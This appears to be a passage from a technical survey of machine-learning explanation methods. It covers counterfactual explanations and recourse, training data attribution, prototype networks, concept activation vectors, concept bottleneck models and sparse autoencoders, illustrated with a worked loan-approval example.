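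Krishna and colleagues also report that 14 respondents said they had met disagreements in their own work. Twelve of them (86%) resolved the disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve them. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Practitioners would then face fewer conflicting explanations. But methods can agree and still mislead, as gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients do when both assign zero attribution to A's missing home.

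## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have produced a different output, such as applicant A's application with a home added. Finding one is a systematic way of querying the model directly, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with EU data protection law in mind. They wanted explanations that people could act on or use to contest a decision without first learning how the model works.

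### Searching for the nearest input

Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. For an applicant x, they look for the x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here f is the model, y′ is the desired score and d is a distance. The first term penalises missing the desired score and the second penalises moving far from x. The search raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to y′. Because a search can get stuck, the method repeats it from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

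Suppose y′ is 0.5 for applicant A and H can take any value from 0 to 1. If λ is below 12.5, the best solution is to change nothing. At λ = 100, H is about 0.22 and the score is 0.4875, which is still a refusal. As λ grows, H approaches 0.25 and the score approaches 0.5, so the recommended change for A is to own about a quarter of a home.

Restricting H to 0 or 1 creates a different problem. Owning a home takes A to 0.8, which is 0.3 from 0.5, while changing nothing leaves A only 0.1 away. The squared penalty is therefore lower for the refusal, however large λ is. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) uses a penalty that falls to zero once the score is safely past the cut-off, so overshooting is not penalised.

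For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is the median gap between people's values for a feature and its median. If the MAD for income is £10,000, a raise of £5,000 counts as half a unit. The formula divides by the MAD, so it fails when the MAD is zero. This happens with many yes-or-no features, such as whether an applicant has a recent default, if only 10% of applicants have one. For categorical features, Mothilal and colleagues instead count any change as 1.

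The choice of distance measure can change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed an 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. With the distance above, the same student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

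For the two Black students in the examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model ignores it.

### Applicants A and B

For A, getting a home is the only single change that would reverse the decision. Losing the job or defaulting on a debt would lower the score to 0.2.

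Applicant B has no job, no home and a recent default, and scores 0:

| What B changes | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 0.2 | Refused |
| Home | 0.1 | Refused |
| Default | 0.2 | Refused |
| Job and default | 0.4 | Refused |
| Home and default | 0.3 | Refused |
| Job and home | 0.6 | Approved |
| All three | 0.8 | Approved |

The smallest change that would reverse the decision for B is getting a job and a home. A search with a target score of 1 might not return this change. If each changed feature counts as one unit of distance and λ is above about 8.3, the squared penalty makes the search also include clearing the default, which B doesn't need to do.

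Counting features also puts B twice as far from approval as A. But if finding a job takes six months and buying a home takes ten years, A needs 10 years and B needs 10.5, so they are almost equally far away when measured by time. If B can't get a mortgage until the default has cleared, the nearest counterfactual is useless to B, who would have to make all three changes in the more distant one. If neither applicant can buy a home, neither has any *recourse*, a change a person can actually make to get a better decision. A bank that tells B to get a job and a home should therefore state how it measured distance and which changes it assumed B could make.

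### Making a counterfactual usable

Later methods add requirements to the basic search. One is that a counterfactual should change few features, because people find a short list of changes easier to follow. The distance above encourages this because it sums absolute differences, whereas squared distance tends to spread small changes over every feature. Mothilal and colleagues also adjust each counterfactual after the search to reduce the number of changes.

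The changed input should also be realistic, unlike the homeowner in the Shapley example who pays no property tax. Some methods therefore search only among inputs that resemble many real records, and others build the counterfactual from real past cases. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce realistic rows of data.

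A realistic input can still describe a change the applicant can't make, such as becoming younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, let the user specify which changes are allowed. For example, age stays fixed, and a person can gain a PhD but not lose one. Their program finds the easiest allowed change that would reverse the decision or proves that none exists, in under a tenth of a second in their experiments. The proof is important to an auditor because a gradient search that finds nothing may have missed a change that would work. The method works for linear classifiers, including the earlier scoring system that gives a point each for a job and a home. *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (2023) lets the applicant specify how hard each change would be.

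Offering several different options makes it more likely that one will suit the applicant. DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, searches for k counterfactuals at once and minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \text{loss}(c_i) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i,x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

The last term rewards variety. With two counterfactuals, the determinant is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are one unit apart and about 0.94 if they are three apart. But only two inputs to the loan model result in a loan, so A's second option is to buy a home and default on a debt, which scores 0.6. DiCE lets users rule out suggestions like this by restricting which features can change and by how much.

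Changing one feature can also change others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. An ordinary search would suggest raising the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000. But if people in the applicant's position save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the total reaches $225,000.

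Side effects can also make the advice ineffective. In another of their examples, moving a rice paddy uphill should improve the yield, but higher ground is colder, so the predicted yield may not change. Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the set of actions that takes the least effort and whose combined consequences change the decision. This requires a causal model of how the features affect one another. Wachter and colleagues had avoided such models because accurate ones are hard to build. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) deals with cases where the causal model is only partly known.

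### Images and text

The smallest change to an image that changes a classifier's output is usually noise too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation, and Wachter and colleagues point out that finding one is the same optimisation as finding a counterfactual. They suggest that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. The noise is in a sense a faithful explanation, since adding it would have changed the output, but it doesn't show how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

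Most remedies use a generative model to keep the result realistic. Augustin and colleagues (2022) add some noise to a photograph, then use a diffusion model to remove it while gradients steer the image towards the wanted class. An ordinary classifier's gradients tend to produce adversarial noise again, so the method also uses gradients from a second classifier trained to resist such noise. The pictures are much easier to understand, but they depend on three networks, only one of which made the decision. A realistic edit may also change several things at once, such as a person's smile and apparent age, without showing which change affected the decision.

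For text, MiCE (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) masks the words that most affect the output and uses a language model to fill the gaps, trying different amounts of masking to keep the edit small. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes a more general tool, CFNOW, which converts images and text into table-like features. CFNOW first finds any change that flips the output, then improves that change. Researchers have also extended counterfactual explanations to agents by looking for situations in which an agent would have acted differently.

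### Recourse that expires

It may take B years to get a job and a home, and the bank may have retrained its model by then. Even with the same model, B could be refused again if the bank raised its cut-off. If the cut-off rose from 0.5 to 0.65, A would still get a loan after buying a home, but B's score would only reach 0.6.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, tested whether recourse still works after a model is retrained. They trained a model, computed recourse for the people it rejected, and then trained a second model with the same settings on newer, corrected or geographically different data. In criminal justice, education and credit, the second model would still have rejected some people who made exactly the changes computed from the first. Under some simplifying assumptions, they also proved that recourse that requires smaller changes is more likely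 to fail, because it tends to stop just past the decision boundary. For a linear model, suppose the distances past the boundary are exponentially distributed with a mean of one unit. If the boundary then moves half a unit against the applicants, 1 − e^−0.5, or about 39%, of the recourse fails.

The usual fix is to require more change from the applicant. ROAR, from *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), looks for changes that would still work if the model shifted. In tests on synthetic data, recourse from every method failed more often as the data shifted further, but ROAR's failed much less often than the others'. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) mentions a related method, RoCourseNet, which optimises the model and its recourse together.

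In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) show that this safety margin has a social drawback. Robust recourse steers people towards resembling the kinds of applicants who make up most of the successes in the data, and these applicants usually belong to the majority group. In hiring, that could mean telling a self-taught programmer to get a degree. In 7,020 runs on 39 datasets, more durable recourse generally went with larger gaps between groups. Some methods kept requiring more of applicants even after this had stopped making the recourse more durable.

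One proposal gives the bank some responsibility for keeping its past advice valid. When it retrains, it can build several equally accurate models, which the Rashomon effect makes possible, and deploy the one that approves the most applicants who followed that advice. If each model has a probability p of approving a returning applicant, and the bank draws k of them independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.5 and k = 3, that is 87.5%. The real gain is smaller because the bank can deploy only one model for everyone. In experiments on this proposal, choosing from 10 models still helped, and choosing from 100 helped more, but the best model sometimes rejected applicants who had followed the advice. A bank could also honour its advice until a stated date, whatever the new model's decision, and accept the extra credit risk.

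### Unequal and manipulated recourse

Recourse can be unequal between groups even without retraining. One measure compares the average effort recourse requires of rejected people in each group. Another, *social burden*, multiplies that average by the group's rejection rate. If recourse takes two units of effort on average in both groups, but the model rejects 20% of one and 60% of the other, the burdens are 0.4 and 1.2. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) credits Gupta and colleagues with the first study of this kind of fairness, and extends it to actions and their causal effects.

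A dishonest lender can pass such an audit with a model that favours one group. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, exploited searches that improve an input step by step and stop when no small step helps. They trained models on which the search stopped at large changes for everyone, so men and women appeared to need changes of similar size. But after a small adjustment to a man's record, such as changing his age by half a year, the search found a much smaller change. On loan and crime data, these adjustments made the changes the favoured group needed 2 to 20 times smaller, and the models were no less accurate.

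Adding noise to the starting point, searching over fewer features and using a simpler model all made the search harder to manipulate. An exact search prevents this particular manipulation because it would find the counterfactual that requires a smaller change even without the perturbation to the input. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) presents an exact search for random forests that is guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual under the chosen distance.

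Even an exact search can leave the lender with a choice. In the example from Karimi and colleagues, suppose the MAD is $25,000 for salaries and $5,000 for bank balances. Raising the salary to $100,000 and raising the balance to $30,000 are then both changes of exactly one unit, and a bank that wants deposits could mention only the second. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) calls this an unchecked power of decision makers. It also warns that such advice assumes increasing a favorable feature never lowers the score. An applicant told to earn £45,000 might earn £50,000 and still be refused if the model's score falls again at higher incomes.

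Showing every option would limit the lender's power but also reveal more of the model. It might help to separate sufficient changes from necessary ones. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient from necessary reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods give a sufficient reason for one person. For B, getting both a job and a home is sufficient and necessary. The applicant with two routes needs to be told that neither is required.

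### How current methods compare

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, using the same data splits and models because these had often differed between earlier studies. No method was best on every measure. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which both use generative models, almost always achieved the desired output with realistic inputs. CADEX and the method of Wachter and colleagues found inputs closer to the original, though often less realistic ones. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features. Average running times ranged from under a second to more than 470 seconds.

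Advice for a whole population was less reliable. AReS, which searches for general rules instead of individual answers, worked for only 17% of the people it was applied to in a census dataset. GLANCE, which produces separate advice for each subgroup, worked far more often.

The benchmark covers logistic regression and neural networks but not tree ensembles. It doesn't yet measure robustness or fairness, so a method could score well on it and still give B advice that fails the next time the bank retrains its model.

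## Tracing a prediction back to training examples

Training data attribution estimates how the model's output for the same application would change if a given training example had been absent, whereas a counterfactual explanation changes the application and keeps the model fixed. If the bank refused applicant A partly because a clerk had mistyped a past borrower's record, the methods in the earlier sections would not find that record.

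The most direct method is *leave-one-out retraining*, in which the bank deletes the record, trains the model again in the same way and compares A's two scores. Checking every record takes one training run per record. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained each small network on half of them in 17 seconds. Even at that speed, 50,000 runs would take one processor almost ten days. For a language model that takes months to train, even one extra run is usually impractical.

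### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017) applied a shortcut from statistics to this problem in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Training looks for weights that minimise the average *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. Each example pulls the weights towards values that would suit it better, and at the minimum these pulls cancel out. Removing an example upsets the balance, so the weights move until the remaining pulls cancel again. The influence function estimates the effect of this movement from the trained model, without retraining:

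$$\text{change in test loss} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here n is the number of training examples, z is the one removed, and z_test is the case to explain. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the training loss on z changes with the weights. H, the *Hessian*, holds the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how quickly the gradient of that loss changes as the weights move. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H converts it into a change in the weights, and the gradient of the test loss converts that into a change in the loss on z_test. A positive result means the model would do worse on z_test without z.

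A training example can resemble the test case and still harm the prediction. Koh and Liang show a handwritten 7 in the training data that made a model less confident that another 7 was a 7, even though a search for similar images would have listed it as support.

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is far too large to invert. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by repeatedly multiplying it by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. They repeat this procedure for each test case, and the result gives the influence of every training example. With logistic regression on handwritten digits, their estimates for the 500 most influential images closely matched the results of actual retraining.

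### The mean of 2, 4 and 9

Suppose a model has a single weight and gives the same prediction for everyone. If its loss is half the squared error, training on the target values 2, 4 and 9 sets the prediction to their mean, 5. Removing the 9 and retraining lowers the prediction to 3, a change of −2.

The influence function gives a different number. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated change in the prediction is −4/3, or about −1.33.

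The estimate falls short because it uses the slope at the starting point. If the 9 has weight w and the other numbers keep a weight of 1, the mean is (6 + 9w)/(2 + w). Near w = 1, the mean falls by 1.33 per unit of weight removed. This rate rises as w shrinks, because the total weight shrinks too. It reaches 3 at w = 0 and averages 2 over the whole removal.

For any mean, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate. It is 50% larger than the estimate with three numbers but only about 1% larger with a hundred, because removing one number in a hundred barely changes the total weight. An older correction divides the estimate by one minus the example's *leverage*, which measures how much the example's own value affects its prediction. The leverage here is 1/3, so the correction divides −1.33 by 2/3 and gives exactly the true change, −2.

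More data improves influence estimates less when a large group of examples is removed at once. Suppose the bank had set A's score of 0.4 by averaging the outcomes of ten past borrowers like A, four of whom repaid. Influence functions estimate that removing one of the six who defaulted would add 0.04, so the estimated score after removing two is 0.48, still a refusal. The true score would be 4/8 = 0.5, an approval. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a second-order term to reduce this kind of error and show that it improves the estimates for linear models.

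### Fragile estimates in deep networks

The formula assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum and that training has reached it. Deep networks usually meet neither condition. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the formula's estimates with the results of retraining on networks of increasing size. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 weights and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network. Training without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also lowered the rank correlation from 0.97 to 0.51 in a tiny network for classifying flowers.

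On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining was unreliable. Training for two more passes over the data without removing any images changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of deleting one training image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the estimates are fairly accurate answers to a different question. They traced most of the mismatch to three causes:

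- A network has many good solutions. Retraining from scratch may reach a different one, while the influence function stays near the current one.
- Users add a small number to the Hessian, called damping, so that they can invert it. This also holds the weights close to their current values.
- Training often stops early, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" defines the *proximal Bregman response function* as an alternative to retraining as the target for influence estimates. It describes the network that results from raising the loss on the removed example while penalising changes to the weights and to the predictions on the training data. For ResNet-20 on handwritten digits, influence estimates had a correlation of 0.09 with retraining from scratch and 0.81 with this target.

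The reply works well for a developer looking for mislabelled records, who mainly needs a list to check. It doesn't help someone who claims that A would have got the loan without a certain record, since that is a claim about retraining. The two sets of experiments also differed in which examples were removed. Basu and colleagues mostly removed the 40 with the highest estimated influence, while Bae and colleagues removed random ones. When Basu and colleagues tried less influential examples on a small network, the estimates' accuracy dropped sharply there too, so the top of an influence ranking is probably more reliable than the rest.

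### Following training, or repeating it

TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), avoids the Hessian by following the training process. If a training step uses only example z, it moves the weights against z's gradient, which lowers the test loss by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these amounts over saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

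$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}})=\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}};\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_t)$$

θ_t is the set of weights at checkpoint t and η_t is the learning rate. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares TracIn to Integrated Gradients, because in the ideal version the contributions of all training examples add up to the total change in test loss. That version needs plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because it would be far too slow. The practical version costs one gradient per training example at each checkpoint. It also describes the training run that happened, and if z had been absent, every later step would have been different.

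To build a datamodel, Ilyas and colleagues train many networks, each on a random half of the training data, and record each network's output on the test case. They then fit a sparse linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were in the training subset. LIME fits a similar formula, but uses words or image patches instead of training examples.

On CIFAR-10 they trained 300,000 networks this way, which took eight processors about a week. The same networks can be used for every test image. Predicted and actual outputs on new subsets had a correlation above 0.99. The datamodels also showed that many correct predictions were fragile. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4% of the total) was enough to make the networks misclassify the test image. Mislabelling 35 images had the same effect.

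### Scoring attributions by retraining on subsets

The same idea provides a test for other methods. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, call it the *linear datamodeling score*. They draw 100 random halves of the training set, train five networks on each and average the five outputs to reduce the effect of random seeds. An attribution method predicts the output for each half by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The final score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many test cases. (Researchers also use retraining to test feature attributions.)

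The score uses ranks, so it doesn't reflect the size of the effects. In the mean example, the influence estimates for removing the 9, the 4 or the 2 are changes of −1.33, 0.33 and 1 in the prediction. The real changes are −2, 0.5 and 1.5. Every estimate is a third too small, but the order is right, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though the same kind of error changed the decision in the bank example.

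Park and colleagues designed their own method, TRAK, to do well on this test at a low cost:

1. Approximate the network by a function that is linear in its weights, so that each training example's gradient acts as its input.
2. Shorten the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix, which roughly preserves how similar they are to one another.
3. Apply an influence formula for logistic regression to the shortened gradients.
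4. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest to zero.

TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels and used less than a hundredth of the computation on average. It was as fast as TracIn and predicted the results of retraining significantly better. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that the linear approximation causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Shortening the gradients too much can destroy this separation too. The proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, which leaves out many neural networks.

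Datamodels and TRAK describe what a training procedure does on average over random seeds. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) studies a single model instead. It fixes the seed and the data order, then computes the exact gradient of the output with respect to each training example's weight by working back through the entire training run. Ilyas and Engstrom tested its predictions by removing random 1% subsets of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the real outcomes, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance.

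According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), each of these gradients takes about as much compute as training the model. One gradient predicts the effect of removing any subset, but only for one test case, so explaining a thousand decisions separately would take roughly as much compute as a thousand training runs. MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning small changes in the data weights have steady, predictable effects. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so developers would have to modify them first.

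### Large language models

Work on large language models mostly uses approximations to the Hessian that take less compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the target that Bae and colleagues proposed, so it doesn't claim to predict the result of retraining from scratch. A newer method, TrackStar, approximates the Hessian from correlations between compressed gradients. Building that approximation takes a pass over the training data.

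It is hard to tell whether these methods find the right documents. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which TrackStar was worse than BM25, an ordinary keyword search, at finding documents that state a given fact. In another study it cites, on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, the supporting documents were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Some of these misses may be correct by the leave-one-out definition of influence, because if a hundred documents state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, removing one should barely change the model's prediction.

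Sindlinger and colleagues therefore removed every training sentence with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"). They trained one model with those sentences and another without them. If only the model that had seen the sentences preferred "himself" to "herself", they checked whether influence methods ranked those sentences highly. The models were small, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but many didn't have the property, and that share varied with the method, model size and property.

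Scoring a full training corpus took so much computation that one team sampled five million sentences instead. Checking the scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), or nearly eight months on one GPU. Better software is reducing some of this computing time. *dattri-LLM* (2026) reports that its library runs on average 3.2 times faster than the fastest existing ones.

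*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) measures how training on a generated text changes a model's loss on its training samples, rather than the reverse. The method trains the model slightly towards a text it has generated and, separately, slightly away from it, then finds the training samples whose losses change most. This avoids using the Hessian but still requires running the altered models over the training samples. In the paper's own tests, the method beat earlier ones on measures of influence.

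*Concept Influence* (2026) computes each training example's influence on a measure of a chosen behaviour instead of on the test loss. Sindlinger and colleagues report that this finds examples of the behaviour more directly, whereas ordinary influence tends to return examples that share general topics with the query.

Researchers also disagree about what attribution is for. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues for judging methods by whether they improve decisions about what data to train on. A writer could still be unable to use a method that does well on that test to find out whether her book affected a particular answer.

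### Prototype networks and resemblance

Prototype networks, such as the bird classifier ProtoPNet from Rudin's group, explain predictions by example more simply. They compare parts of an image with patches of training images, called prototypes, and use the matches to calculate the prediction, so the explanation is faithful in that sense. It doesn't show what the network would have predicted if the matching image had been absent from the training data.

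People often don't see the resemblance between the image patches that a prototype network matches. In *HIVE* (2021), participants rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's similarity scores was only 0.06, and for ProtoPNet it was not significant. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) reports a study of 15 people in which only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as fully useful for identifying the class.

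Later designs have not clearly solved this. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) had people compare 1,156 pairs of prototypes and matched patches, and all but one of the newer methods did worse than ProtoPNet. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes that look about 17% closer to the input than those of the best earlier method, but measured this with software that approximates human judgement. That result needs checking with people, because ProtoTree's similarity scores were so far from people's ratings.

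## Explaining through concepts and internal features

A saliency map, like the matched patches in a prototype network, shows which part of an image mattered but not which property of that part did. If a map highlights the chest of a person the network labelled a doctor, the network may have responded to a white coat, a stethoscope or a woman's body. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* argues that people usually want to know whether a concept such as "woman" mattered, which pixel scores don't show.

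In this research, a concept is a pattern in a network's internal activity. Each neuron in a layer produces a number for a given photograph, and together these numbers define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. If photographs of striped things tend to lie further along one direction than other photographs do, that direction can represent the concept "striped".

An explanation based on such a pattern depends on three claims that are easy to confuse: that the pattern is present, that its name is correct, and that the network uses it to produce the output. Suppose the bank replaces its loan formula with a network that reads scanned applications, and one direction in a layer separates homeowners from everyone else. The layer then contains information about home ownership. But if homeowners are exactly the people who pay property tax, as in the Shapley example, the name "pays property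 tax" fits the pattern as well as "owns a home" does. The network might also calculate the score without using the pattern.

### Testing a concept with examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user define a concept with pictures. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), works as follows:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as striped objects, and some random images. Thirty pictures from a search engine were sometimes enough.
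2. Record the activity that both sets produce in one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary.
3. For each photograph of the class under study, such as zebras, calculate how quickly the zebra score rises as the layer's activity moves along v.
4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises.

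Step 3 is a directional derivative, which is the gradient of the score multiplied by v:

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$

Here f(x) is the layer's activity for photograph x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns that activity into the zebra score. In a layer with two neurons, if the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. Because S is positive, the photograph counts towards the TCAV score, and it counts as much as one with a larger S. If S is positive for 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

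Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. The test removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras in one layer. But a concept can pass the test even if it hardly matters. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average score of 0.52 would be about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5. The test also can't detect a mislabeled concept. If every striped example was photographed outdoors, the vector will mix stripes with daylight on every run.

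To test TCAV against a known answer, the team printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions, then measured accuracy on photographs without captions. A network that stayed accurate must have been using the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people then looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to each network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. They did not see TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show how well people understand them.

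### Predicting concepts before the label

TCAV looks for concepts in a trained network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) instead builds them into the model's design. The first part of a concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and the second part predicts the label from that list alone. In the bank's case, the first part would read the scanned pages and output J, H and D, and the second part could be the loan formula. If the first part missed the title deed in a homeowner's application, a clerk could change H from 0 to 1, which could turn a refusal into an approval.

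The bottleneck caused little or no loss of accuracy on knee X-rays. With ten concepts, such as bone spurs, the typical error in grading arthritis was 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. With 112 attributes for 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of birds and the ordinary network 17.5%. The bottleneck model got about 3% of the attributes wrong, while linear classifiers used to predict the same attributes from the ordinary network got 9.3% wrong. This is a problem for TCAV, which relies on such classifiers.

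Koh and colleagues also simulated an expert correcting the model's concepts, which made its predictions substantially more accurate. Experts have limited time, so it matters which concepts they check. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) found that, for the same number of corrections, a well-informed choice of concepts could make the remaining error more than ten times smaller than the existing approach did. Correlated concepts may need several corrections, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes designs that model these correlations. Labelling the data also takes work. According to *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), most of these models learn from data that records both which concepts are present and which are absent.

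A bottleneck can also carry information beyond its named concepts, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose two applicants both have a job, no home and no default. The first part of the bank's model outputs probabilities, with H = 0.3 for the applicant from a wealthy postcode and H = 0.1 for the other. A clerk would read both as "probably no home", but the formula gives the applicants 0.52 and 0.44, so the bank approves only the first. The postcode affected the decision even though it isn't one of the concepts.

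The training method affects how easily this happens. Koh and colleagues tried three:

- *Independent* training teaches the second part using the true concept values, so it never learns to use stray decimals.
- *Sequential* training teaches it using the first part's predictions, and it can learn to use whatever those contain.
- *Joint* training adjusts both parts together to minimise the label error plus λ times the concept error, which rewards the first part for passing on anything that helps.

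On the bird data, the error rate was 24.0% with independent training and 19.9% with joint training at a λ of only 0.01. Some of that improvement may come from leakage. The usual design, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), has a separate internal value for each concept, and training that value to predict its concept doesn't stop it from carrying other information.

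A concept can also have the wrong name even if the model predicts it accurately. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post hoc methods to check what the concepts responded to, and found that the concepts didn't match anything meaningful in the input. Those methods have their own faults, but the way the bird data was labelled could cause such a mismatch. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. A crow whose wings are out of sight still has the label "black wings", so a network can get that concept right by recognising crows.

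### Features without a list of concepts

TCAV and bottleneck models both need someone to choose the concepts first. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds its own features. Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons to represent them. An SAE learns a much larger set of features and rebuilds the layer's activity from a few of them at a time:

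$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

x is the layer's activity, h lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises total feature activity, which keeps most features at zero for any given word.

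The penalty can also produce misleading features. Everything red is coloured, so an SAE could activate two features for a red object, "red" and "coloured". The penalty is lower if "red" carries both meanings and "coloured" responds to every colour except red. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call this *feature absorption* in *SAEBench*. They describe a feature for words starting with S that might respond to 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%. Anyone who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't registered the first letter of the missed words.

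The features don't come with descriptions. In the standard procedure, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the description is scored by the accuracy of those predictions. A high score supports the description, but it doesn't show that the feature affects the output, and it may not show that the feature came from training. Heap and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) that SAEs also found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights.

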